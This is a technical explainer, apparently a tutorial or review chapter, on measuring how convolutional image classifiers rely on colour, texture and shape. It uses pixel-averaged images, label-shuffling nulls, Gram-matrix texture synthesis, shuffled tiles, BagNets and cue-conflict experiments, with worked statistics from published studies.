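The most useful baseline for a single colour is again a plain grey, ideally of similar brightness. Random noise is less suitable because it has its own texture. When *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gave ImageNet networks 1,000 noise images, ResNet-50 labelled 78.8% of them "window screen" and VGG-16 labelled 98.9% "doormat". A copy of the network with random weights is another good baseline because any pattern that also appears there doesn't come from training.

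### The pixel-averaged test by Carletti and colleagues

In 2022, Carletti and colleagues ran the test on networks with ordinary training and on networks with adversarial training. An adversarial example is an image with a change that is small, often too small for people to notice, but that makes a network mislabel it. In adversarial training, an attack first searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the network's error on a training image, and the network then learns from the altered image:

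$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the error. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Most of the tests measure that size with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixels and channels. On CIFAR-10, each attack took seven steps, each in the direction that raised the error fastest. Networks trained this way are called robust.

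A standard ResNet-18 labelled 8.00% of the pixel-averaged CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where chance is 10%. Robust versions trained with budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 scored 16.66%, 15.57% and 17.57%. As the budget rose from 0.5 to 2, their accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 88.34% to 64.43%. Carletti and colleagues also trained with budgets of 3 and 4 but give no pixel-averaged scores for these. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the standard network scored 1.08% and the robust ones 1.18%, 1.40% and 2.76%.

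On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.264% and the most robust version 0.428%, with chance at 0.1%. Percentages this small are easier to judge as counts. The validation set has 50,000 photographs, so the standard network was right 132 times and the robust one 214 times, where guessing would give 50. The counts for the other designs, worked out from the published percentages, are similar:

| Network | Standard | Budget 0.5 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 |
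|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 146 | 151 | 173 | 228 |
| ResNet-50 | 132 | 170 | 185 | 214 |
| Wide ResNet-50 ×2 | 102 | 159 | 199 | 210 |
| Wide ResNet-50 ×4 | 92 | 156 | 223 | 202 |
| VGG-16 | 149 | – | 195 | – |

The robust ResNet-50 in the last column labels 56.13% of the ordinary photographs correctly, about 28,000 of them. It can therefore recognise fewer than one in a hundred of these from their mean colour alone.

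Carletti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network more responsive to plain colours because the network lacks capacity. In their robust networks, many feature maps were nearly copies of each other, and more of them were active almost everywhere for every image. They argue that such a network handles complex patterns poorly and relies on simple features such as colour instead. If so, wider networks should depend less on colour, but the table doesn't show this consistently. From ResNet-50 to the widest version, the count falls from 214 to 202 at a budget of 5 but rises from 185 to 223 at a budget of 3.

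Another explanation is that an attack needs a large perturbation to change an image's overall colour. With pixel values from 0 to 1, shifting one channel of a 32×32 picture by 0.1 everywhere has an L2 norm of 3.2, which exceeds the budget of 2. In a 224×224 picture, the same shift has a norm of 22.4, more than four times the largest budget. An attack can erase faint texture with a much smaller perturbation, so overall colour is one of the cues that remain dependable during adversarial training.

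The shape of the filters may also contribute. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training produces smooth filters, which block pixel-wise noise. A filter's response to a plain colour depends only on its kernel totals. These should be larger in a smooth filter, because neighbouring weights have similar values and cancel less. Nobody seems to have compared the kernel totals of standard and robust networks, although it would take only a few lines of code.

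### Chance level and the right null

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a network that labels every plain colour "bird" gets exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 right, or 10%. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a network that gives every plain colour a single label gets exactly 50 right. A network with one dominant default class would therefore score at chance, and networks often favour one class on images with little content. The CIFAR-10 network in *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020), for example, labelled nearly all random-noise images "bird".

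Using only a few labels also limits the score, because each ImageNet label can be right at most 50 times. A network that uses only five labels for all plain colours can't exceed 250 correct answers, or 0.5%, even if colour identifies those five classes perfectly. The standard ResNet-50's 132 correct answers require at least three labels, and the robust network's 214 require at least five. But 214 could also come from a network that spreads the colours over hundreds of labels and does slightly better than guessing on each. Carletti and colleagues report only accuracies, which don't distinguish these cases, so a tester should also report how many labels the network used and what share of the images each received.

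A score needs a null, the range of scores to expect if mean colour and class were unrelated. The textbook choice treats every image as an independent guess with a probability of $1/K$ of being right, where $K$ is the number of classes. For $N$ images, this binomial model has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{N\,\tfrac{1}{K}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)}$$

which is 30 correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet. But the network doesn't guess, and its labels may be very unevenly distributed. A better null keeps the network's answers, shuffles the true labels among the photographs and counts the matches. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range to compare with the real score.

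For a test set with equally large classes, the result of the shuffling has a simple formula. The average is $N/K$, and if the network gives label $k$ to a share $q_k$ of the images, the standard deviation is very nearly

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{K}\Big(1-\sum_k q_k^2\Big)}$$

The standard deviation from shuffling the labels is zero if the network gives every colour the same label, and equals the binomial value if it spreads the colours evenly over all classes. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network labels 90% of the plain images "bird" and 10% "ship", and gets 1,050 right, 50 more than expected by chance. Under the binomial model, that is 1.7 standard deviations above chance, and a tester would probably dismiss it. Shuffling gives a standard deviation of 13, which puts the score 3.7 standard deviations above chance and shows that the network connects some colours with the right class.

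Shuffling is even more important when the classes differ in size. If 30% of the test photographs show ships and "ship" is the default class, the network scores 30% without using colour. Under the binomial model with ten classes, where chance is 10%, this would look like a very large effect. Shuffling centres the null distribution on 30% instead.

On a balanced test set, the shuffled standard deviation can't exceed the binomial value, so the published scores can be checked without knowing the label shares. The standard ResNet-50's 132 correct answers are at least 11 standard deviations above the 50 expected by chance, so it isn't guessing. The standard ResNet-18 scored 8.00% on CIFAR-10, which is 200 answers short of the 1,000 expected by chance, or at least six standard deviations. A network that gave every colour the same label would have scored exactly 10%, so this one must be responding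 to colour and giving different colours different labels, but its labels are wrong more often than chance.

The difference between standard and robust networks is less certain than it looks from the counts. For ResNet-50 it is 82 answers, which is more than four standard errors if the only uncertainty is which photographs were in the test set. But a small shift of one boundary in the colour cube can change the count for a single class by dozens, and another training run might shift several boundaries. The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over training runs.

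Consistency across networks is better evidence. Carletti and colleagues also tested 15 ImageNet networks trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value separately (the L∞ norm). All 28 robust networks, including the 13 in the table, scored higher than the standard network of the same design, though one did so by only five answers. These results are not independent, because they share five standard networks and one set of photographs. The claim that more robustness brings more colour bias is less well supported. Under the L∞ limit, ResNet-50 got 176, 161, 157, 182 and 170 right as the attack budget rose from 0.5 to 8.

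### The ceiling

Mean colour gives little information about most classes, so no network could score highly on pixel-averaged images. The highest possible accuracy is that of the best classifier given only the mean colour. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on the mean colours of photographs as a baseline for their own method. These classifiers reached 6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 5% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 1% for guessing.

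The CIFAR-100 figure puts the results in proportion. A useful measure is the share of the distance from chance to ceiling that the network covers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{chance}}$$

The most robust CIFAR-100 network with a published score reached only 2.76%, but that is (2.76 − 1)/(6 − 1), or about 35%, of the linear classifier's gain over chance with the same information. For the standard network, the share is under 2%. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because a better classifier would probably beat 6%. Baradad and colleagues used at most 20,000 training photographs for this task, and a linear classifier can't fit a class whose colours fall into two separate groups.

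No comparable figure seems to exist for CIFAR-10 or for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but a tester can compute one. The tester first takes the mean colour of every training photograph after the usual resizing and cropping, then trains a flexible classifier to predict the class from the three colour values. Nearest neighbours works well. It gives each test colour the most common class among, say, the 200 closest training colours. The tester should choose the number of neighbours using held-out training photographs, because choosing it on the test set would inflate the ceiling.

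Training a CNN on the plain images is slower but also works. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, did this to identify which of three collections a photograph came from. Their ConvNeXt-Tiny, trained on a million images from each collection, reached 48.5% accuracy on mean colours, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 82.0% on the original photographs. When they randomly shuffled the pixels in each image instead, accuracy was 52.2%, so the full range of colours in a picture added less than four percentage points to the accuracy from mean colour alone.

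Most of the success on mean colours came from one collection, YFCC, whose photographs are darker. The network often confused the other two. An average score can obscure this difference, so both the ceiling and the network's score should be broken down by class.

### Coloured borders on ordinary photographs

In their second experiment, Carletti and colleagues painted a red, green, blue or white border over the edges of ordinary test photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. On ImageNet the border was 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 pixels wide. A 5-pixel border covers 8.7% of a 224×224 picture, and with it robust networks lost more than twice as much accuracy as standard ones. Robust networks' losses also varied more between the four colours. On CIFAR-10 the borders were only 1 to 4 pixels wide, but they covered 12% to 44% of each 32×32 picture.

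Unlike plain fields, photographs with a coloured border still contain their objects, so they test whether a network responds to added colour when shape and texture are also available. The border disturbed robust networks more, as expected if they give more weight to overall colour.

But besides adding colour, a border hides part of the scene, adds a sharp rectangular outline and changes the strip next to the padding. It hardly changes the mean colour, since a white 5-pixel border raises a channel's mean only from 0.45 to about 0.50. Yet the change is large by the standards of adversarial training. On a uniform picture with a mean of 0.45, its L2 norm would be about 63, while the largest training budget was 5. Robust networks were not trained against changes of this size and may handle them badly, whatever the colour.

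Another test by Carletti and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible. They arranged four copies of each ImageNet photograph in a 448×448-pixel square. This leaves the mean colour unchanged, yet robust networks again lost more accuracy than standard ones. Carletti and colleagues suspect that robust networks depend more on the object being in the centre. A border doesn't move the object, but the four-copy test shows that robust networks can be more fragile for reasons unrelated to colour.

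The variation between border colours is better evidence than the average loss because all four borders hide the same pixels. If hiding those pixels were the only problem, every colour would do equal damage. But the outline's contrast also differs between colours, which could explain part of the variation. Carletti and colleagues report only the mean and spread over the four colours, so their results don't show which colour did the most harm or which labels replaced the correct ones.

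A stronger version would add a border in the photograph's own mean colour. This hides the same pixels but leaves the overall colour almost unchanged, so the additional loss from a blue border would be due to its colour or contrast. The tester could then check whether the blue border raises the same logits as a plain blue field, which would mean that the two experiments measure the same response. Lapuschkin and colleagues took a similar approach with sky-coloured padding, tracking the "aeroplane" score on about 3,800 landscape-format and 900 portrait-format photographs of other things. The change in score shows the direction of the effect as well as its size.

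### Newer networks

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the pixel-averaged test on a network from 2025 or 2026. Carletti and colleagues planned to study vision transformers next, but there appear to be no plain-colour results for those models. The procedure would work on these networks unchanged, because it requires only the logits.

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It rotated the hues of ImageNet photographs and found that the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-34 dropped sharply at some angles. A second ResNet-34, additionally trained to imitate a network that had learned from recordings of brightness changes, was about equally accurate at every angle. Standard training can still produce a CNN that depends on colour in photographs, but the result doesn't show whether such a network would label a single-colour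 image any better than the ResNets of 2022.

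## Making and using texture images

A texture image contains edges, spacings and fine patterns as well as colour. To make one, a tester can photograph a surface or a crowd of similar objects, synthesise an image with the same statistics as a photograph, or cut a photograph into patches and rearrange them. None of these methods isolates texture completely, because colour and small shapes remain in all three. Synthesis and cutting also add artefacts.

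### Photographs of surfaces and repeated objects

Geirhos and colleagues collected 48 texture photographs, three for each of 16 everyday categories such as "elephant", "clock" and "bottle". Most came from web searches for the category's name plus the word "texture". Animal textures were patches of skin or fur that filled the frame, while textures for man-made objects typically showed many copies of the object side by side. Each network assigned the image one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which counted as correct if it belonged to the image's category ("tabby cat" for "cat").

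ResNet-50 gave the patch of elephant skin a probability of 81.4% for "Indian elephant", 10.3% for "indri" (a black-and-white lemur) and 8.2% for "black swan". Indris and black swans don't have wrinkled skin, but both lack bright colours, so the network may be responding partly to colour. Tinting the patch would test this.

AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 recognised almost all 48 texture photographs because Geirhos and colleagues replaced any that one of the four networks misclassified. They needed reliable textures for their cue-conflict images, which combine the texture of one class with the shape of another. But searching until three photographs pass would give an accuracy of 100% even if only one candidate in ten passed. The 48 photographs therefore show that recognisable textures exist for all 16 categories, but not how often a network would recognise a typical photograph of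 elephant skin.

Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, avoided this selection. They used the Describable Textures Dataset, which *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) introduced. The dataset contains 5,640 web photographs, each filled by a texture and sorted under one of 47 adjectives, such as "striped" and "scaly". They gave all the photographs to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and counted the labels the network assigned for each adjective.

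| Texture | Most frequent label | Second most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| honeycombed | honeycomb, 73.1% | chain mail, 7.1% |
| striped | zebra, 38.1% | tiger, 16.9% |
| dotted | bib, 24.8% | shower curtain, 14.8% |
| zigzagged | maze, 15.3% | envelope, 13.1% |
| scaly | honeycomb, 13.5% | tile roof, 7.1% |

"Zigzagged" is the median case, so the most frequent label covered no more than 15% of the photographs for about half of the textures. Hoak and McDaniel traced one surprising label, "bib", to the training set, where they easily found bibs with polka dots. Also surprisingly, none of the three most frequent labels for "scaly" was a fish or reptile. Hoak and McDaniel suggest that the training photographs of these animals varied too little in texture, or that the network learned the animals' shapes or colours instead. Size may also matter, since scales look much larger in a close-up than in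 a photograph of a whole fish.

The strongest associations between texture images and classes are the least informative, because some ImageNet classes are textures. *Using Filter Banks in Convolutional Neural Networks for Texture Classification* (2016) sorts 28 ImageNet classes into a texture group, including "honeycomb", "velvet", "wool" and "stone wall". If a honeycombed photograph shows an actual honeycomb, "honeycomb" is the correct label.

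"Velvet" is also among the three most frequent labels for 19 of the 47 textures, which suggests that it serves as a default class for images without an object. A later score by Hoak and colleagues, the Texture Association Value, corrects for such classes. For texture $i$ and class $j$ it is

$$\text{TAV}_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1-TH_i)\;PO_{ij}\,(1-OH_j)$$

Here $PT_{ij}$ is the share of images with texture $i$ that the network labels $j$, and $PO_{ij}$ is the share of images labelled $j$ that have texture $i$. The entropy $TH_i$ measures how widely the labels given to texture $i$ are spread, and $OH_j$ measures how widely the textures labelled $j$ are spread. "Velvet" scores low because images with that label come from many textures. The entropies must lie between 0 and 1, so the base of the logarithm must be the number of alternatives. With a natural logarithm, both brackets can become negative,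 and their positive product would then wrongly indicate a strong association.

### Synthesis from Gram matrices

To test the texture of one particular photograph, a tester can synthesise it. Gatys and colleagues describe a texture by the correlations between a network's feature maps. If $F_{ip}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$, the Gram matrix of a layer is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}F_{jp}$$

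Suppose a layer with two channels and four positions has activations of (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Its Gram matrix has entries $G_{11} = 1 + 4 = 5$, $G_{22} = 1 + 1 = 2$, and $G_{12} = 2$, because both channels are active only at the third position. Putting the positions in the order 3, 1, 4, 2 changes the channels to (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) but leaves the matrix unchanged, as does any other reordering applied to both channels. Reordering only the second channel, to (1, 0, 0, 1), would lower $G_{12}$ to 1. The matrix therefore records how strongly features respond and which of them respond in the same places, but not where those places are.

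Synthesis then searches for a new image with the same matrices:

1. Run the photograph through a trained VGG-19 and compute the Gram matrix $G^l$ for each chosen layer $l$.
2. Fill a new image with random noise, run it through the same network and compute its matrices $\hat G^l$.
3. Measure the mismatch between the two sets of matrices.
4. Compute how the mismatch changes with each pixel of the new image, and adjust the pixels to reduce it. The network's weights stay fixed.
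5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the adjusted image until the mismatch stops falling.

The mismatch is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij}-\hat G^l_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $N_l$ is the number of channels, $M_l$ the number of positions and $w_l$ the weight of the layer. Gatys and colleagues adjusted the pixels with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, and replaced the network's max pooling with average pooling, which gave slightly cleaner images. If the new image is to have a different size from the photograph, each Gram matrix must first be divided by its number of positions, as in *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016).

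The choice of layers determines how much shape the texture image keeps. In VGG-19, a single activation depends on 3×3 pixels in the first layer, 16×16 after the second pooling layer, 52×52 after the third and 124×124 after the fourth. Gatys and colleagues found that matching only the first layer gave images with little structure, while matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer gave natural textures almost indistinguishable from their sources. When they applied the method to an ordinary ImageNet photograph, the texturised image kept the local details but lost the overall arrangement. Since 124 pixels is more than half the width of a 224-pixel image, a texturised dog may still have complete eyes and ears.

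Synthesised images can also retain some information about position. One source texture had a yellow box in its bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near that corner in the synthesised images, although a Gram matrix stores no positions. Gatys and colleagues found feature maps in VGG-19 that were highly active only along their edges, and suspected that zero padding was the cause. If such a map is active together with the features of the box, the Gram matrix records that the box is near the border.

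The method also failed on some very regular structures, such as brick walls, and it failed completely when VGG-19 had random weights. A network similar to AlexNet left a grid pattern across the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, report that practitioners know the method does not work with ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons not yet fully understood. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, ran it on 12 networks, including five ResNets and three DenseNets. Some of the networks gave visibly better textures than others.

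Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Every Filter Extracts a Specific Texture in Convolutional Neural Networks*, offer an informal explanation of why Gram matrices capture the look of a texture. They replaced one feature map in a layer of VGG-19 with the sum of all the maps, set the others to zero, and searched for an image that would produce these activations. Each filter they displayed produced its own texture, whichever of two photographs they started from. Filters in later layers produced more colours and more intricate patterns. The diagonal of a Gram matrix measures how strongly each filter responds, and so roughly how much of its texture the image contains. But a real photograph is unlikely to activate only one filter in a layer, so these images may exaggerate how specialised the filters are.

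A network's Gram matrices also don't group textures as people do. De Paolis and colleagues computed Gram matrices for the photographs in the Describable Textures Dataset, sorted the photographs into 47 clusters by the similarity of their matrices, and compared the clusters with the dataset's 47 adjectives. A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits of information, but the best layer of any network reached about 2.7, which is equivalent to sorting the photographs perfectly into only six or seven equal groups. An image that matches a photograph's Gram matrices may therefore lack something that people consider part of the texture.

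Ge, Mishra and colleagues synthesised textures without a neural network in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021). They took two patches from each ImageNet photograph, one from the centre and one from a random place, usually 96×96 pixels each. An older type of algorithm then built a new image pixel by pixel, each time copying a patch pixel whose neighbours resembled those already in place around the new one. The resulting textures are not biased towards the features of VGG-19, but they leave out much of the photograph, since two such patches cover at most 37% of a 224×224 picture.

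### Rearranged patches

Cutting a photograph into square tiles and shuffling them takes milliseconds and needs no optimisation. Shuffling keeps every pixel, so the mean colour and range of colours stay the same. It also preserves any shape that falls within a single tile. A 224×224 photograph cut into 56-pixel tiles has 16 tiles, and one of them may hold a whole face.

The tiles meet in straight seams that were not in the photograph. A 3×3 filter in the first layer straddles a seam at about 10% of its positions with 32-pixel tiles, 22% with 16-pixel tiles and 42% with 8-pixel tiles. A network may respond to this grid as if it were a fence or a window screen. Shuffling photographs of other classes with the same tile size reveals such a response, because the shuffled images have the same seams.

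Ge and colleagues used a variant that draws patches from random places instead of using every tile once, so the colours match the photograph's only on average. They varied the patch size at random between 16 and 72 pixels, partly because a single convolutional layer could otherwise detect the regular lines between patches.

The altered images were used to train networks without labels, by pushing the representation of a photograph away from that of its altered version. Training with patch images also reduced the average similarity between photographs and their synthesised textures from 0.41 to 0.19 at the stronger of two settings, although the training included no synthesised textures. The patch and synthesis methods must therefore preserve some of the same features.

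| Method | Colour | Shapes that remain | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a surface or crowd | natural colours of the surface | whole objects, if it shows a crowd | unusual scale |
| Gram synthesis | approximately that of the source | up to 124 pixels with layers up to the fourth pooling layer | border traces, flaws in regular patterns |
| Shuffled tiles | exactly that of the source | anything that fits inside a tile | straight seams |

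### Evidence that texture is enough

Because Geirhos and colleagues selected their photographs, larger sets of images are needed to estimate how often texture is enough to identify an object. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name ImageNet objects using only Gram matrices, which discard the positions of a layer's features. The classifier reached a top-five accuracy of 87.7% with the matrices from VGG-19's last pooling layer, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

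This result is weaker evidence for texture than it seems. Each activation in the last pooling layer can depend on 268×268 pixels, which is larger than the 224×224 picture. A feature there could respond to the complete outline of an elephant, and the Gram matrix would keep that response. The matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, compared with the layer's 25,088 activations, so it isn't a crude summary. The linear classifier is only a probe, so VGG-19's own output layers may use other information.

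Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on texturised images. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% on ordinary photographs to 79.4% on texturised ones (probably top-five accuracy, which they report elsewhere), while people found many of the texturised images hard to recognise. VGG-16 can therefore classify most photographs from texture and small shapes alone. However, the images were made by Gram synthesis, which preserves what a VGG network measures and so favours a VGG classifier. The result may not carry over to a ResNet.

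*Localizing Interpretable Multi-scale informative Patches Derived from Media Classification Task* (2020) uses a classifier, AnchorNet, that evaluates each patch separately and ignores how the patches are arranged. AnchorNet's accuracy still fell from 71.1% to 62.5% on texturised ImageNet photographs, so synthesis must have damaged the patches themselves. Part of VGG-16's loss probably has the same cause, so that network may depend on layout even less than its score suggests.

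Results differ widely between classes. When Ge and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on textures they had made without a network, it achieved high accuracy on several classes, such as "dishrag" and "plaque". None of these classes belongs to the 16 categories used by Geirhos and colleagues. An average over 1,000 classes can obscure a few that a network can recognise almost entirely from texture.

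A network may also represent shape even when texture is sufficient. Hermann and colleagues recovered texture with 80.9% accuracy and shape with 66.2% from the activations of ResNet-50's last convolutional block. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to recover than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). Accuracy for shape then declined towards the output in both networks.

### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge took a different approach and built networks that cannot use large shapes. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 filters. As a result, each activation in its last convolutional layer depends on a patch of only 33×33, 17×17 or 9×9 pixels, depending on the version. The network computes 2,048 features for every patch, turns them into evidence for each class, and averages this evidence over the picture:

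$$z_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of $P$ overlapping patches, $f$ computes its features, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. The order of the patches doesn't affect the average. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

Geirhos and colleagues report these top-five accuracies on ImageNet:

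| Network | Patch width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% |
| ResNet-50 | whole picture | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge's own figures are slightly higher, at 87.6% for BagNet-33 and 80.5% for BagNet-17, which they describe as equal to AlexNet.

Some of the patches with the most evidence are not textures in the everyday sense. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, book jackets by printed text, and the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold it up for the camera. A beak is a small shape, so BagNets also use some shape under Burgert and colleagues' definitions.

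BagNets show that local patches are enough to label most ImageNet photographs, but not that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on them, because Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets under a restriction that a ResNet-50 doesn't have. The accuracy gap of 6.5 percentage points between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 doesn't measure how much the ResNet uses shape either, because the ResNet may use outlines even in photographs that a BagNet labels correctly from patches.

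Brendel and Bethge ran several tests of whether ordinary networks work like BagNets. In one, they divided photographs into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with its mean colour, first one patch at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of replacing the patches individually add up to the effect of replacing them all, provided the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, so they did not simply add up local evidence.

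In another test they masked the 100 patches of 8×8 pixels that a BagNet ranked as most important, about 13% of the picture. Masking the patches ranked highest by BagNet-17 reduced the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. For ResNet-50, the best of four methods that calculate importance from the network itself reduced it only to 0.38. The ordinary networks clearly use many of the same patches as the BagNet. The higher figure for ResNet-152 again suggests that deeper networks draw on more than local evidence, although they may just be less sensitive to small masks.

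### A graded series for one photograph

Pixel averaging, pixel shuffling, synthesis and tile shuffling all start from a single photograph, so a tester can order the results by how much of the photograph they preserve. No published study seems to have run the whole series on one trained classifier, though some have covered parts of it. Gatys and colleagues synthesised textures from a photograph using more and more network layers, but did not give the results to a classifier. Zeng and colleagues compared mean-colour images with shuffled-pixel images, but used networks they had trained on such images.

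| Image | What it adds to the previous one | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | – | – |
| Shuffled pixels | the full range of colours | strong pixel-sized noise |
| Synthesised texture | edges, spacings, small shapes | noise disappears, synthesis flaws appear |
| Shuffled tiles | larger shapes, original pixels | seams appear |
| Original photograph | layout and outline | seams disappear |

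The order only makes sense if the tiles preserve larger shapes than the synthesis does. A texture synthesised with layers up to the fourth pooling layer can contain shapes of 124 pixels, which are too large for a 56-pixel tile. Stopping at the third pooling layer makes the texture look less natural but limits its shapes to 52 pixels, so the 56-pixel tiles come next in the series. The tester should also shift the colour channels of the synthesised image until their means match the photograph's. All five images then have the same mean colour, so mean colour can't cause a change in the score.

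The score at each step is the logit of the photograph's class minus the average of all logits for the same image. Shuffling and synthesis involve chance, so the tester should average the scores of perhaps ten versions of each intermediate image. The tester also needs the same series for photographs of other classes, to show how the noise, flaws and seams alone affect the score. For an elephant photograph, the tester plots $s_k - t_k$, where $s_k$ is its score for "Indian elephant" at step $k$ and $t_k$ is the average score for "Indian elephant" at step $k$ of the other photographs.

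Suppose the elephant photograph gives scores of 0.5, 1.5, 6, 7 and 9, and the other photographs give 0.4, 1.4, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.2. The differences are 0.1, 0.1, 4.5, 5.8 and 8.8. Shuffling the pixels raises the score by 1 for both the elephant and the other photographs, so the increase comes from the noise and not from the elephant's colours. The difference first rises with the synthesised texture, where it reaches about half of its final value. If the differences were instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 8.8, nearly all of the rise would come with the original layout.

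If the difference is lower for shuffled tiles than for the synthesised texture, the seams between tiles may have hidden the texture or cut through small shapes that the synthesis had kept. Larger tiles should then raise the difference again. The tester should also run the series on many photographs of the class, because the texture may be hidden in any one of them, as when mud covers an elephant's skin.

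The size of each rise depends on the order of the steps. As with the imaginary ship classifiers, if either skin or outline is enough for a network, its score would already have risen with the synthesised texture, so the steps would not reveal its use of the outline. If a network needs both, its score would rise only at the last step, as it would for a network that uses the outline alone.

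## Setting texture against shape, and removing each in turn

A network can label a patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant", but a photograph of an elephant also contains an outline. Two kinds of experiment test what a network does when it has both cues. The first combines the texture of one object with the shape of another and records which of the two the network predicts. These experiments have led researchers to call convolutional networks texture-biased. The second kind weakens texture, shape or colour in ordinary photographs and measures the loss of accuracy, and has led other researchers to deny that the networks are texture-biased. Two papers from 2026 disagree about which conclusion is right.

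### From silhouettes to cue conflict

In a study presented in 2019, Geirhos and colleagues began by removing cues from images. They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of their 16 categories, and made a greyscale version, a black silhouette and an edge drawing of each. Both people and networks recognised almost all of the originals and the greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings.

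These results suggest that the networks need texture. However, a network trained on photographs has never seen an edge drawing, so it may fail because the texture is missing or because the whole type of image is unfamiliar. Results on a plain blue image are ambiguous for the same reason.

Cue conflict was meant to avoid this by keeping both shape and texture but taking them from different classes. Geirhos and colleagues made the images by style transfer. Like texture synthesis, this method matches the Gram matrices of a texture image, but it also keeps the new image's deeper feature maps close, position by position, to those of an object photograph. The result might be a cat with elephant skin. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, both cues came from the same category, so 1,200 contain a conflict. All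 four tested networks had classified every source photograph correctly, so an unrecognisable source can't explain a wrong answer.

For one image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, "indri" 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%. It gave the same three labels to the patch of skin alone. Adding the cat's outline changed the probabilities but didn't bring any kind of cat into the top three.

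Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Geirhos and colleagues scored people and networks by the same measure:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that name the shape's category, and $n_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that name the texture's. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The preference for texture also appeared in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

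### Answers that drop out of the formula

If a network labels an image of a cat with elephant skin "dog", the shape-bias formula ignores the answer because it matches neither the shape nor the texture. This can make a network look better at recognising shape than it is. Suppose that on the 1,200 images, network A gives 60 shape answers, 40 texture answers and 1,100 others, for a shape bias of 60%. Network B gives 480 shape answers and 720 texture answers, for a shape bias of 40%. A scores higher, although B recognises the shape eight times as often.

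Hermann and colleagues report separately how often each network named the shape and the texture. AlexNet named the shape in 19.3% of the images and Inception-ResNet v2, a much more accurate network, in 19.8%, but their shape biases were 37.5% and 27.9%. The difference comes almost entirely from texture, which AlexNet named in 32.1% of the images and Inception-ResNet v2 in 51.2%. Almost half of AlexNet's answers matched neither cue.

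Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both cues in such images. The participants identified the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore arise partly because people can't name some of the textures. This would also fit a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which a new group of people had to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, but still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this bias to the difficulty of ignoring shape, and both explanations could be true.

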